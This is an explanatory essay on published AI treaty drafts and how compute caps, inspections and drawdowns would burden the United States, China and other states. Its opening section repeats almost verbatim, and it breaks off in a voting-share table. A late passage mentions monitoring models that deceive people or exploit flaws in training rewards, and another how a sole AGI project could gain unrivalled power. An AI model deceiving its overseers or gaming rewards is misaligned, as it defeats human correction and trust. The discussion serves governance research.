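# How published AI treaty drafts divide the burden between leading and other states

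## The drafts and the burdens they impose: caps, inspections and drawdowns

An AI treaty draft is a proposed text or detailed design for an international agreement that would limit how capable AI systems may become, or who may build them. Since 2023 several research and campaign groups have published such drafts. They are private proposals and bind nobody. The groups fear that companies will build AI that outperforms people at most mental work before anyone knows how to control it, and they doubt that any one company or state will stop while its rivals continue.

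The burden such an agreement would place on a state depends on the state's role in AI development. The leading states are the United States and China, where companies develop most frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). All others are non-leading states. Some have their own AI industry, some supply chips or chipmaking machines, and many do neither. A limit that ends a billion-dollar project in Tennessee may have no effect in a country with no large data centres.

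### Training compute, chips and data centres

Most of the drafts state their limits in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An AI model is a very long list of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. Engineers count the additions and multiplications as floating-point operations, or FLOP, and write the totals as powers of ten, so a step from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP is a tenfold increase.

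*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and gives two reasons for using training compute as the unit. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so the total works as a first filter for models that may be dangerous. Compute also comes from physical hardware that has few suppliers and that outsiders can find and count. The main weakness the paper reports is that the link between compute and capability is only an observed pattern. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold permits more capable models each year.

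The operations run on AI chips, processors designed for this sort of calculation. Computing capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. Companies install AI chips by the thousand in data centres, which supply power and cooling. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, used 200,000 chips. Its hardware cost $7 billion and it needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry of November 2026, that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, China, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power.

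Several drafts share a limit of 10^24 FLOP. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual for training, and a well-run job might get 40% of that. On a rough estimate, a thousand H100s would reach the limit in about a month, and the whole Horinger site would reach it in under nine hours if one job could use all of it. Domestic rules have started with higher thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP, and that President Biden's executive order set its reporting duty at 10^26.

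### The drafts, from 2023 to 2025

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) proposes that one international body should be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium everywhere else. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level in all areas. MAGIC is a research paper, and it expressly leaves aside political feasibility and the legal rules that a ban would need.

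Miotti (2023) wrote *Taking control* for the governments about to meet at the UK AI Safety Summit that autumn. The policy paper combines MAGIC with a global cap of 10^24 FLOP and a rule that companies must show a dangerous system to be safe before they build it. In November, Miotti and Akash Wasil followed it with *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty of fourteen articles, including clauses on ratification and withdrawal. The draft borrows from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Tolga Bilge's AI treaty blueprint of the same year.

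Miotti and Bilge then wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024) with Dave Kasten and James Newport for the campaign group ControlAI. Under this phased policy plan, countries would first pass domestic measures meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, for twenty years. International institutions would follow to keep those measures in place.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty was first proposed without a public text. A reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* who asked to see draft treaty language was told that none was public yet and that a paper was coming. Scholefield and colleagues, two of them from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with extinction risks, published the paper in March 2025. It combines a literature review with recommendations for a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause a model's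 development if it found the risk unacceptable.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in California, published the longest of the drafts in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China, and includes a full example agreement with commentary on each part. It builds on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose website hosts a related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

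Other designs give more states enforcement powers. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, for example, proposes giving every participating nation the means to monitor and halt dangerous AI development anywhere in the world.

A treaty text with articles shows which states have which obligations, but a policy plan or research paper often leaves this open, so readers have to infer the burden on a given state.

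### Three burdens and two things that offset them

A cap is a limit above which training an AI model, or holding computing hardware, is forbidden or needs permission. MIRI's draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Under a training cap, a state gives up the training that its companies, universities or armed forces would otherwise have done. A state with no plans for such training gives up the option to do it later, which it might never have used.

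Inspection means any check by outsiders that a rule is being followed, from reading records to keeping a permanent presence in a data centre. A challenge inspection is made at short notice at a suspected site. Inspections fall mostly on states with many chips, but never only on them, because inspectors looking for secret facilities also have to search places where nothing has been declared. Inspections cost money and can expose secrets, and Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan.

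A drawdown is a duty to reduce, move, switch off or destroy something that a state or its companies already have, so it can apply only to states that already have chips or models. This could mean moving chips into monitored buildings or withdrawing a model from use. While a cap blocks plans, a drawdown takes away something that someone has paid for and, in the case of a popular model, that millions of people may be using.

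A share in decisions can partly make up for these burdens, for example a vote on the level of the cap or a seat on the body that judges violations. So can a share in benefits, which could be money, access to AI services or research results. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's early output to be scientific and medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share with one more member, and they count on this to attract states. The promise in the 2023 compute cap treaty is weaker, since its parties undertake only to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures for sharing benefits, with no amount or mechanism specified.

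A coalition can also use benefits to persuade reluctant states to join. Scher and colleagues suggest offering these states security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing economic sanctions if the offer fails. For a non-leading state, the value of joining therefore depends partly on how unpleasant the coalition can make staying out.

### Why one rule can bind one state

Suppose that companies in Northland trained a model last year with 10^26 FLOP and plan a larger one, while Southland's best laboratory has never used more than 10^22. Both countries sign a treaty whose only rule is a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. Northland's companies must cancel their plan, but Southland's laboratory may still train a model with up to 100 times as much compute as it has ever used.

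The 2023 compute cap treaty consists almost entirely of uniform rules, which are worded identically for every party even if their effects differ. Its duties begin "Each State Party undertakes", and the text does not name the United States or China as a special case.

A differentiated rule gives named states, or classes of state, different duties or rights. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, allows the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 to keep their weapons, but requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party gives up the right to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections of its nuclear facilities.

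An agreement can treat states alike in its caps but differently in its governance. MIRI's draft applies the training cap worldwide, while the United States and China are the initial members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other states may join the council later, but at the start they would have to follow the cap without having a seat.

### Who has the computing power

The burden a uniform rule places on each state depends on where the chips are and who trains the large models. No census exists, and the best estimates count different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate which country the chips ended up in. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* sorts chips by the company that owns them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers 500 large machines.

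| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China | All other states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI computing power since 2022, by country where it ended up (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 72% | about 10%, including chips China makes itself | about 18%, by subtraction |
| AI computing power by owner (Epoch AI, Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | 71% with five American companies alone | just over 5%, without smuggled chips | no separate figure |
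| Performance of 500 AI supercomputers (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | Early 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10%, by subtraction |

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* makes clear that a company with headquarters in one country may build its data centres in another, so ownership is a poor guide to location. An American company's data centre in the Gulf might count as American in a table of owners, but the duty under a treaty to admit inspectors would presumably fall on the host government.

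China's share is the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly 3% of the world's stock. Adding it to the legally owned 5% gives about 8%, close to the customs-based figure. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled. China's first declaration under any treaty might therefore differ widely from outside estimates, whether or not it was honest.

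New computing capacity doubles about every nine months, according to the October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and these shares would be different by the time a treaty was signed in 2028. Recent changes have favoured the United States. Epoch AI found that the share owned by Chinese companies had fallen over time, and it expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

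The models themselves are even more unevenly distributed. A chart by Dror Poleg, with data to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. The chart uses Epoch AI's database of notable models and divides multinational projects equally among the countries involved. It covers only models in that database with compute estimates, so it doesn't measure everything a country can do.

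The remaining states still have leverage, because one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A government with few large models of its own could still host a factory that the whole regime depends on and that inspectors would want access to.

### The entrenchment charge

The entrenchment charge is that AI limits would keep the present leaders in place and stop others from rising the same way. Critics can easily support it with the figures above. American and Chinese companies reached their position without any international limit on training, but a cap agreed now would constrain anyone who tried to follow them. Northland would keep its engineers, its chips and everything it had learned, while Southland would give up a chance it had not yet had the money to use and would go on renting its AI from abroad. Critics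 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have long objected to its two classes of state on similar grounds.

Parts of the drafts make the charge more plausible. Members of MAGIC would control exports of chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to non-member states. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that security may require broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research. A state could then obey the moratorium in full and still have none of its scientists in the one laboratory exempt from it.

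A low cap does, however, constrain the leading states. At 10^24 FLOP, Northland has to cancel its project. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both exceed the cap, though neither was the largest model of its day. Scher and colleagues state that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Developing countries would not have equality without an agreement either. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that these countries would then have little influence over foreign technology companies and would be likely to suffer some of the worst damage if AI goes wrong.

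How far this reply succeeds depends, I think it is fair to say, on drawdowns more than on caps.

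## The drafts and the burdens they impose: caps, inspections and drawdowns

An AI treaty draft is a proposed text or detailed design for an international agreement to limit how capable AI systems may become, or who may build them. Several research and campaign groups have published such drafts since 2023. They are private proposals and bind nobody. The groups fear that companies will build AI that outperforms people at most mental work before anyone knows how to control it, and they doubt that any one company or state will stop while its rivals continue.

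The burden such an agreement would place on a state depends on the state's position in AI development. The leading states are the United States and China, where companies develop most frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). All others are non-leading states. Some have an AI industry, some supply chips or the machines that make them, and many have neither. A limit that ends a billion-dollar project in Tennessee may have no effect in a country with no large data centres.

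### Training compute, chips and data centres

Most of the drafts state their limits in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers. In training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. Engineers count the additions and multiplications as floating-point operations, or FLOP, and write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is ten times as much as 10^24.

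*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and gives two reasons for using training compute as the unit. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so total training compute works as a first filter for models that may be dangerous. Compute also comes from physical hardware that has few suppliers and that outsiders can find and count. The main weakness the paper reports is that the link between compute and capability is an observed pattern, not a law of nature, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. A fixed threshold therefore permits more capable models each year.

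The operations run on AI chips, which are processors designed for such calculations. Computing capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, where one equals the capacity of a single H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. Companies install thousands of AI chips in data centres, buildings that supply power and cooling. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, used 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. In China, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry of November 2026.

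Several drafts share a limit of 10^24 FLOP. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual for training, and a well-run job might get 40% of that. At that rate, a thousand H100s would reach the limit in about a month, and the whole Horinger site, if one job could use all of it, would reach it in under nine hours. Domestic rules have started higher. Scholefield and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP, and that President Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26.

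### The drafts, from 2023 to 2025

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) proposes that one international body be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium everywhere else. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level in every domain. The proposal is a research paper, and it expressly leaves aside political feasibility and the legal rules that a ban would need.

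*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) addresses the governments that were about to meet at the UK AI Safety Summit that autumn. It combines MAGIC with a global cap of 10^24 FLOP and a rule that companies must show certain powerful systems to be safe before building them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Akash Wasil, 2023) followed in November. It is written in treaty language and has fourteen articles, including clauses on ratification and withdrawal. It borrows from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention and an AI treaty blueprint by Tolga Bilge from the same year.

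Miotti and Bilge, with Dave Kasten and James Newport, then wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), a phased policy plan for the campaign group ControlAI. Countries would first pass domestic measures meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, for twenty years. International institutions to keep those measures in place would follow.

When a reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* asked to see draft language, the treaty's proponents replied that none was public yet but that a paper was coming. Scholefield and colleagues, two of them from the Existential Risk Observatory, which focuses on extinction risks, published the paper in March 2025. It reviews the literature and makes recommendations for a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause a model's development if it found the risk unacceptable.

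In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation, published its own draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It describes a coalition led by the United States and China, and includes the full text of an example agreement with detailed commentary. The draft starts from the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose website hosts a related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

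Other designs spread enforcement power more widely. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, for example, would give every participating nation the means to monitor and halt dangerous AI development anywhere in the world.

Readers can look up each state's obligations in a treaty text with articles. A policy plan or research paper often leaves these obligations unspecified, so readers have to infer the burden on a given state.

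### Three burdens and two things that offset them

A cap is a limit on AI training or computing hardware that nobody may exceed, or that they may exceed only with permission. MIRI's draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A training cap burdens a state by preventing training that its companies, universities or armed forces would otherwise have done. A state that planned no such training loses an option it may never have used.

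Inspection means any check by outsiders that a state is following a rule, from reading records to a permanent presence in a data centre. A challenge inspection takes place at short notice at a suspected site. Inspections fall mostly on states with many chips, but never only on them, because inspectors looking for secret facilities also have to search places where nothing has been declared. Inspections cost money and can expose secrets, and Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the risks of their own plan.

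A drawdown is a duty to reduce, move, switch off or destroy something that a state or its companies already have, such as by moving chips into monitored buildings or withdrawing a model from use. A cap blocks only plans, while a drawdown takes away something that someone has already paid for and, in the case of a popular model, that millions of people may be using. Only a state that already has chips or models can have this duty.

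A share in decisions or in benefits can partly make up for these burdens. A share in decisions could be a vote on where to set the cap or a seat on the body that judges violations. A share in benefits could be money, access to AI services or research results. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's early output to be scientific and medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share with one more member, and they count on these discoveries to attract states. The promise in the 2023 compute cap treaty is weaker, since its parties commit only to collaborate in good faith on measures for sharing benefits, with no amount or mechanism specified.

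Benefits can also be used to persuade reluctant states to join. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure, with economic sanctions as a fallback. For a non-leading state, the value of joining therefore depends partly on how unpleasant the coalition can make staying out.

### Why one rule can bind one state

Suppose companies in Northland trained a model with 10^26 FLOP last year and plan a larger one, while the best laboratory in Southland has never used more than 10^22 FLOP. Both countries sign a treaty whose only rule is a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. Northland's companies must cancel their plan, but Southland can still train a model with a hundred times the compute of any it has made.

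The 2023 compute cap treaty sets uniform rules, which are worded identically for every party even if their effects differ. Most of its duties begin "Each State Party undertakes", and its articles do not treat the United States or China as a special case.

A differentiated rule gives different duties or rights to named states or classes of state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, allows the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 to keep their weapons, but requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party gives up the right to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections of its nuclear facilities.

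An agreement can treat states alike in its caps but not in its votes. MIRI's draft applies the training cap to the whole coalition, but the United States and China are the initial members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other states may join the council later, but at the start they would be bound by the cap without having a seat.

### Who has the computing power

How much a uniform rule burdens each state depends on where the chips are and who trains the large models. No census exists, and the best estimates measure different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate which country the chips ended up in. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* sorts chips by the company that owns them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers a set of 500 large machines.

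| Measure | Date | United States | China | All other states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI computing power since 2022, by country where it ended up (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 72% | about 10%, including chips China makes itself | about 18%, by subtraction |
| AI computing power by owner (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | 71% with five American companies alone | just over 5%, without smuggled chips | no separate figure |
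| Performance of 500 AI supercomputers (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | Early 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10%, by subtraction |

By Epoch AI's count, the five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a company with headquarters in one country may build its data centres in another, so ownership is a poor guide to location. A table of owners would count an American company's data centre in the Gulf as American, but under a treaty the host government would presumably have the duty to admit inspectors.

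China's share is the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly 3% of the world's stock. Adding it to the legally owned 5% gives about 8%, close to the customs-based figure. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute. Inspectors who check a Chinese declaration against sales records could therefore be far wrong about how much compute China has.

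These shares would be different by the time a treaty was signed in 2028, because the stock of computing capacity is growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated in October 2026 that new computing capacity doubles about every nine months. Recent changes have favoured the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies' share had fallen over time, and it expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

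The imbalance is even greater for the models themselves. A chart by Dror Poleg, with data to August 2026, shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. Poleg used Epoch AI's database of notable models and divided multinational projects equally among the countries involved. The chart covers only models in that database with compute estimates, so it does not measure a country's full AI capabilities.

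The remaining states also have considerable power, because one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A place with few large models of its own can still host the factories that the regime depends on, and inspectors would want access to those factories too.

### The entrenchment charge

The entrenchment charge is the complaint that AI limits would keep the present leaders ahead and deny others the chance to advance as they did. American and Chinese companies reached their position without any international limit on training, but a cap agreed now would restrict other countries before they could do the same. Northland would keep its engineers, its chips and everything it had learned, while Southland would give up a chance it had not yet had the money to use and would go on renting its AI from abroad. Critics of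 the Non-Proliferation Treaty have long objected to its two classes of state on similar grounds.

Parts of the drafts make the charge more plausible. Members of MAGIC would impose export controls on chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment bound for non-member states. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that security may require many states to join the moratorium but only a few to take part in the most advanced research. A state could then fully obey the moratorium and still have none of its scientists in the only laboratory exempt from it.

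Defenders can reply that a low cap binds the leaders. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, Northland has to cancel its project, and real models already exceed that limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They say outright that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Developing countries would not have equality without an agreement either. Hausenloy and colleagues write that these countries would have little influence over foreign technology companies and would be likely to suffer some of the worst damage if AI goes wrong.

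The strength of this reply depends more on drawdowns than on caps. If the treaty stops only new training, Northland can keep running its 10^26 model while Southland stops at 10^24, and the treaty preserves that gap. Southland would catch up somewhat, because better algorithms and data improve the models possible at a fixed amount of compute, but MIRI's draft would slow this too by restricting research on algorithms. Northland's chips would also keep their value, because they could still run existing models for paying customers.

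As written, the 2023 compute cap treaty would ban developing, possessing or using models above its compute threshold, while MIRI's draft aims to preserve access to current applications. Both would stop the United States from extending its lead with larger models, but only the compute cap treaty would require it to shut down the large models it already runs.

### What the two leading governments have accepted

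Official steps so far are much lighter than any of these drafts. The Associated Press reported in September 2026, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that President Trump and six technology companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and was made with companies, so it creates no duty between states.

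The same month, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. According to ChinaTechNews, in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, whereas MIRI's draft uses "superintelligence" for AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, so the American name does not commit either government to the drafters' view of the danger.

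On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, set out what Washington wanted from the talks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, but said they would still compete. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which a cap of 10^24 FLOP would require him to give up.

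A year earlier, Scher and colleagues had written that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. The closest match between the drafts and the autumn's announcements is modest. The new incident channel resembles the international hotline between leaders on AI threats in Article VIII of the 2023 compute cap treaty, but it comes without the cap that the hotline was meant to support.

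## MAGIC: one international consortium allowed to build advanced AI

Under the MAGIC proposal, a single international laboratory would build advanced AI and everyone else would have to stop. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that a system could become dangerous while it is still in training, so testing finished models would come too late. They argue that someone must monitor training and be able to abort it, which requires one closely guarded facility and a ban on such work anywhere else. Miotti's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* compares the plan to the rules for lethal pathogens. Governments ban research on engineering them or confine it to laboratories with very high biosafety levels, while most drug research continues under ordinary supervision.

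### How the monopoly would work

Member states would first enforce the ban through cloud companies, which rent computing power to most AI developers. Each government would order the cloud companies on its territory to refuse any training run above a set limit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP, and expect that no new domestic monitoring would be needed because these companies already track the size of the jobs they run. The method is weaker where a developer owns its data centres, as xAI does, because the company would be reporting on itself. Members would also verify each other's enforcement, possibly with physical access to data centres.

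Later, members would track the chips themselves. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that in 2023 fewer than a hundred organisations, and probably about thirty, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. They expect that number to grow as chips become cheaper, so they propose a directory of AI chips and controls on the means of making them.

*Taking control*, which Miotti first published with Akash Wasil, adds a lower limit called the danger threshold. Between the two limits, a company could train a model only after convincing a MAGIC-certified regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Below the danger threshold, MAGIC would have no role. The consortium would set and revise the upper limit, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect this limit to fall as algorithms improve. A state that joins when the limit is 10^24 FLOP therefore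 accepts that MAGIC can later lower it. Signatories would meet every year to discuss changes, but Miotti does not say whether they could overrule the consortium.

The laboratory's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and look for designs that people can understand and keep within limits. They would move on to more capable systems only after proving the earlier ones safe, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The site would have no internet connection, and staff would work in separate compartments under background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". Staff could be imprisoned for leaking secrets and could not do similar AI work elsewhere after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues want a neutral location and suggest Singapore, which has strong relations with both the United States and China. They would also consider a network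 of fewer than ten laboratories, though this would be harder to secure.

The MAGIC paper suggests that powerful states such as the United States and China could lead a first group of members. This group would have to promise early and credibly that every other country could take part. In *Taking control*, Miotti instead wanted the United States or the United Kingdom to impose a national cap on its own and then draft the treaty. He hoped that most major AI powers would sign within a year of the November 2023 summit, but no government imposed the cap.

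### Votes, funding, existing models and chips

Neither paper specifies how members would vote. Hausenloy and colleagues promise real influence to states that would otherwise be bystanders, but they don't describe a governing board or set a majority for decisions. They also give no formula for contributions, although states that paid for a machine on the scale of xAI's Colossus would probably ask for votes in proportion to what they paid.

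The moratorium covers training, so a company could keep running and selling a model it had trained before the ban, even if training used a hundred times the permitted compute. MAGIC's researchers would need large existing models for their first experiments, but no rule requires a company to hand one over. Only *Taking control* provides for forcing a model out of use, and only in an emergency. Miotti proposes a "kill switch", a procedure that would let regulators order a developer or cloud company to stop a training run or cut off access to a model already in use. Governments would rehearse it, for example by arranging with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

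Members would record where chips are and control their export, but no company would have to sell, move or destroy the chips it already owned. MAGIC as written therefore includes a cap and inspections but hardly any reduction in existing stocks, and it would leave Northland's lead over Southland in place.

### What the leading states give up and keep

The companies that train the largest models, nearly all of them American or Chinese, would lose the most. They would have to end their frontier programmes, and neither paper proposes compensation for the cancelled projects or the data centres built to run them. The ban would also apply to both countries' armed forces and state laboratories, because it exempts only MAGIC.

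The American and Chinese governments could recover part of this loss inside the consortium. MAGIC would choose its researchers for their expertise, subject to security checks, and most people who have trained a frontier model work for American or Chinese companies. The two governments could also pay the largest contributions. However, MAGIC would balance its research staff internationally as far as possible, and a neutral site would prevent either government from hosting the laboratory and its computers.

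Membership might also help China buy advanced chips. MAGIC's export controls apply to outsiders and to members that break the rules, so a compliant China would have a good argument against the present American restrictions on selling it these chips, though neither paper contains a promise to lift them. The United States has less to gain, since it would trade its companies' lead for a share in a laboratory it might not control.

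### A member with no AI industry, and a state outside

Southland gives up little at first. It loses the option of training above 10^24 FLOP, instructs any cloud companies on its territory, and applies export controls to goods it probably does not make. The controls would cost the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea far more, because their companies sell chips or chipmaking equipment and would lose customers in every country that did not join.

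In return, Southland would receive MAGIC's scientific results and, if the consortium later built safe general-purpose systems, part of the economic gains. Hausenloy and colleagues call for an equitable distribution but do not say whether shares would be equal or based on population or contribution. In some versions of their plan, outside users could also have remote, monitored access to a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power.

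Southland might never see the research itself, because MAGIC would vet findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. A Southland scientist who went to work at MAGIC could not come home and do similar work, so a small country might lose its best people permanently.

A state that did not join would be legally free to train any AI it liked, since a treaty binds only its parties, but it would struggle to buy the chips or the equipment to make them. Miotti also proposes sanctions to persuade such a state to join, and unspecified diplomatic measures to keep it from building AI smarter than humans. The chip controls would hurt even a government with no interest in frontier training, because companies and hospitals use the same chips to run ordinary models. China could stay outside for longer than most states because it has its own chip industry.

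### Whether an exempt developer would be safer

The case for a moratorium rests on the claim that nobody knows how to build very advanced AI safely. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from If Anyone Builds It, also applies that claim to an international laboratory. It argues that researchers who don't know how to control a superintelligence would not learn how by working for a treaty body, just as alchemists could not turn lead into gold by forming a committee.

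*If Anyone Builds It* also doubts that such an institution would keep saying no, since its director might have to refuse thousands of proposals over several decades while researchers promised cures and great wealth. NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on its fatal flight after three postponements, and the Chernobyl operators ran their disastrous test after three earlier attempts. *If Anyone Builds It* says it is less sure about institutions than about machine intelligence.

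Choosing where to set the limit also poses a dilemma. If training just above it is safe, member states will ask why their own projects may not do it, but if such training is dangerous, MAGIC would face the same danger.

Hausenloy and colleagues can answer that a monopoly changes the incentives. Safer designs are less capable or slower to build (a "safety tax"), so a company that adopts them loses to one that does not, but MAGIC would have no competitor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives this reply some support by arguing that a race between the United States and China could push both to lower their safety standards.

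Removing competition does not supply the missing knowledge, however. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for safer architectures so far, and Miotti writes that AI experts do not know how to demonstrate safety in the way he would require of companies. If nobody can produce the proof, MAGIC can follow its own rule only by not using its exemption to build advanced AI.

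A later paper, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), recommends that a central project first measure how hard it is to make an AI system pursue what its makers intend, a problem known as alignment. Staff would track whether models deceive people or exploit flaws in how training rewards them, and whether the remedies still work on larger models. If the results were bad, the project might be able to halt in time. Someone outside the laboratory would also need the power to close it, because the measurements would not help if the director already knew the danger but found it embarrassing to stop. The MAGIC papers do not say which members would have this power.

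States could also adopt the ban without the exemption. Miotti's own compute cap treaty exempts no international developer and provides only for negotiations on an agency to enforce it. The exemption is meant to help attract members by sharing benefits, but the early scientific discoveries would come from narrow systems, which Hausenloy and colleagues say the moratorium would not restrict. An international institute could therefore produce those discoveries without the exemption. It would need the exemption only for general-purpose systems, where the safety objection is strongest.

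A consortium without a ban would achieve much less. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that a new public laboratory would be two or three model generations behind the AI companies and would do little for safety. It says a pause and a merger of all the companies would help, but are probably unrealistic because the companies' chief executives would resist.

### Who would inherit the lead

If MAGIC succeeded, whoever governed it could become extremely powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first project to build AGI could gain such power. The project has to decide which instructions and values the system will follow, and by default its governing board would make the final decision. If the AGI then speeds up the development of its own successors, the project could move so far ahead that no state could resist it. Because all other projects would be banned,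 MAGIC's board would have no rival in reaching that position.

Rendall and colleagues report doubts about such dominance. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a state's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Others expect spies to erase any advantage quickly, though this is less reassuring with MAGIC, whose security rules are meant to keep spies out.

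The MAGIC paper proposes open membership and shared benefits. Neither gives a member control over the laboratory, so control depends on how votes are distributed. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* lists several ways to account for inequality between states, including weighted votes and permanent seats. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, which builds on MAGIC, proposes starting with decision-making modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the European Union.

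Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is more specific, though its author calls it a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. Members would own shares in the project, and their voting power would depend on how many they held.

| Holder | Share of the project |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 52% |
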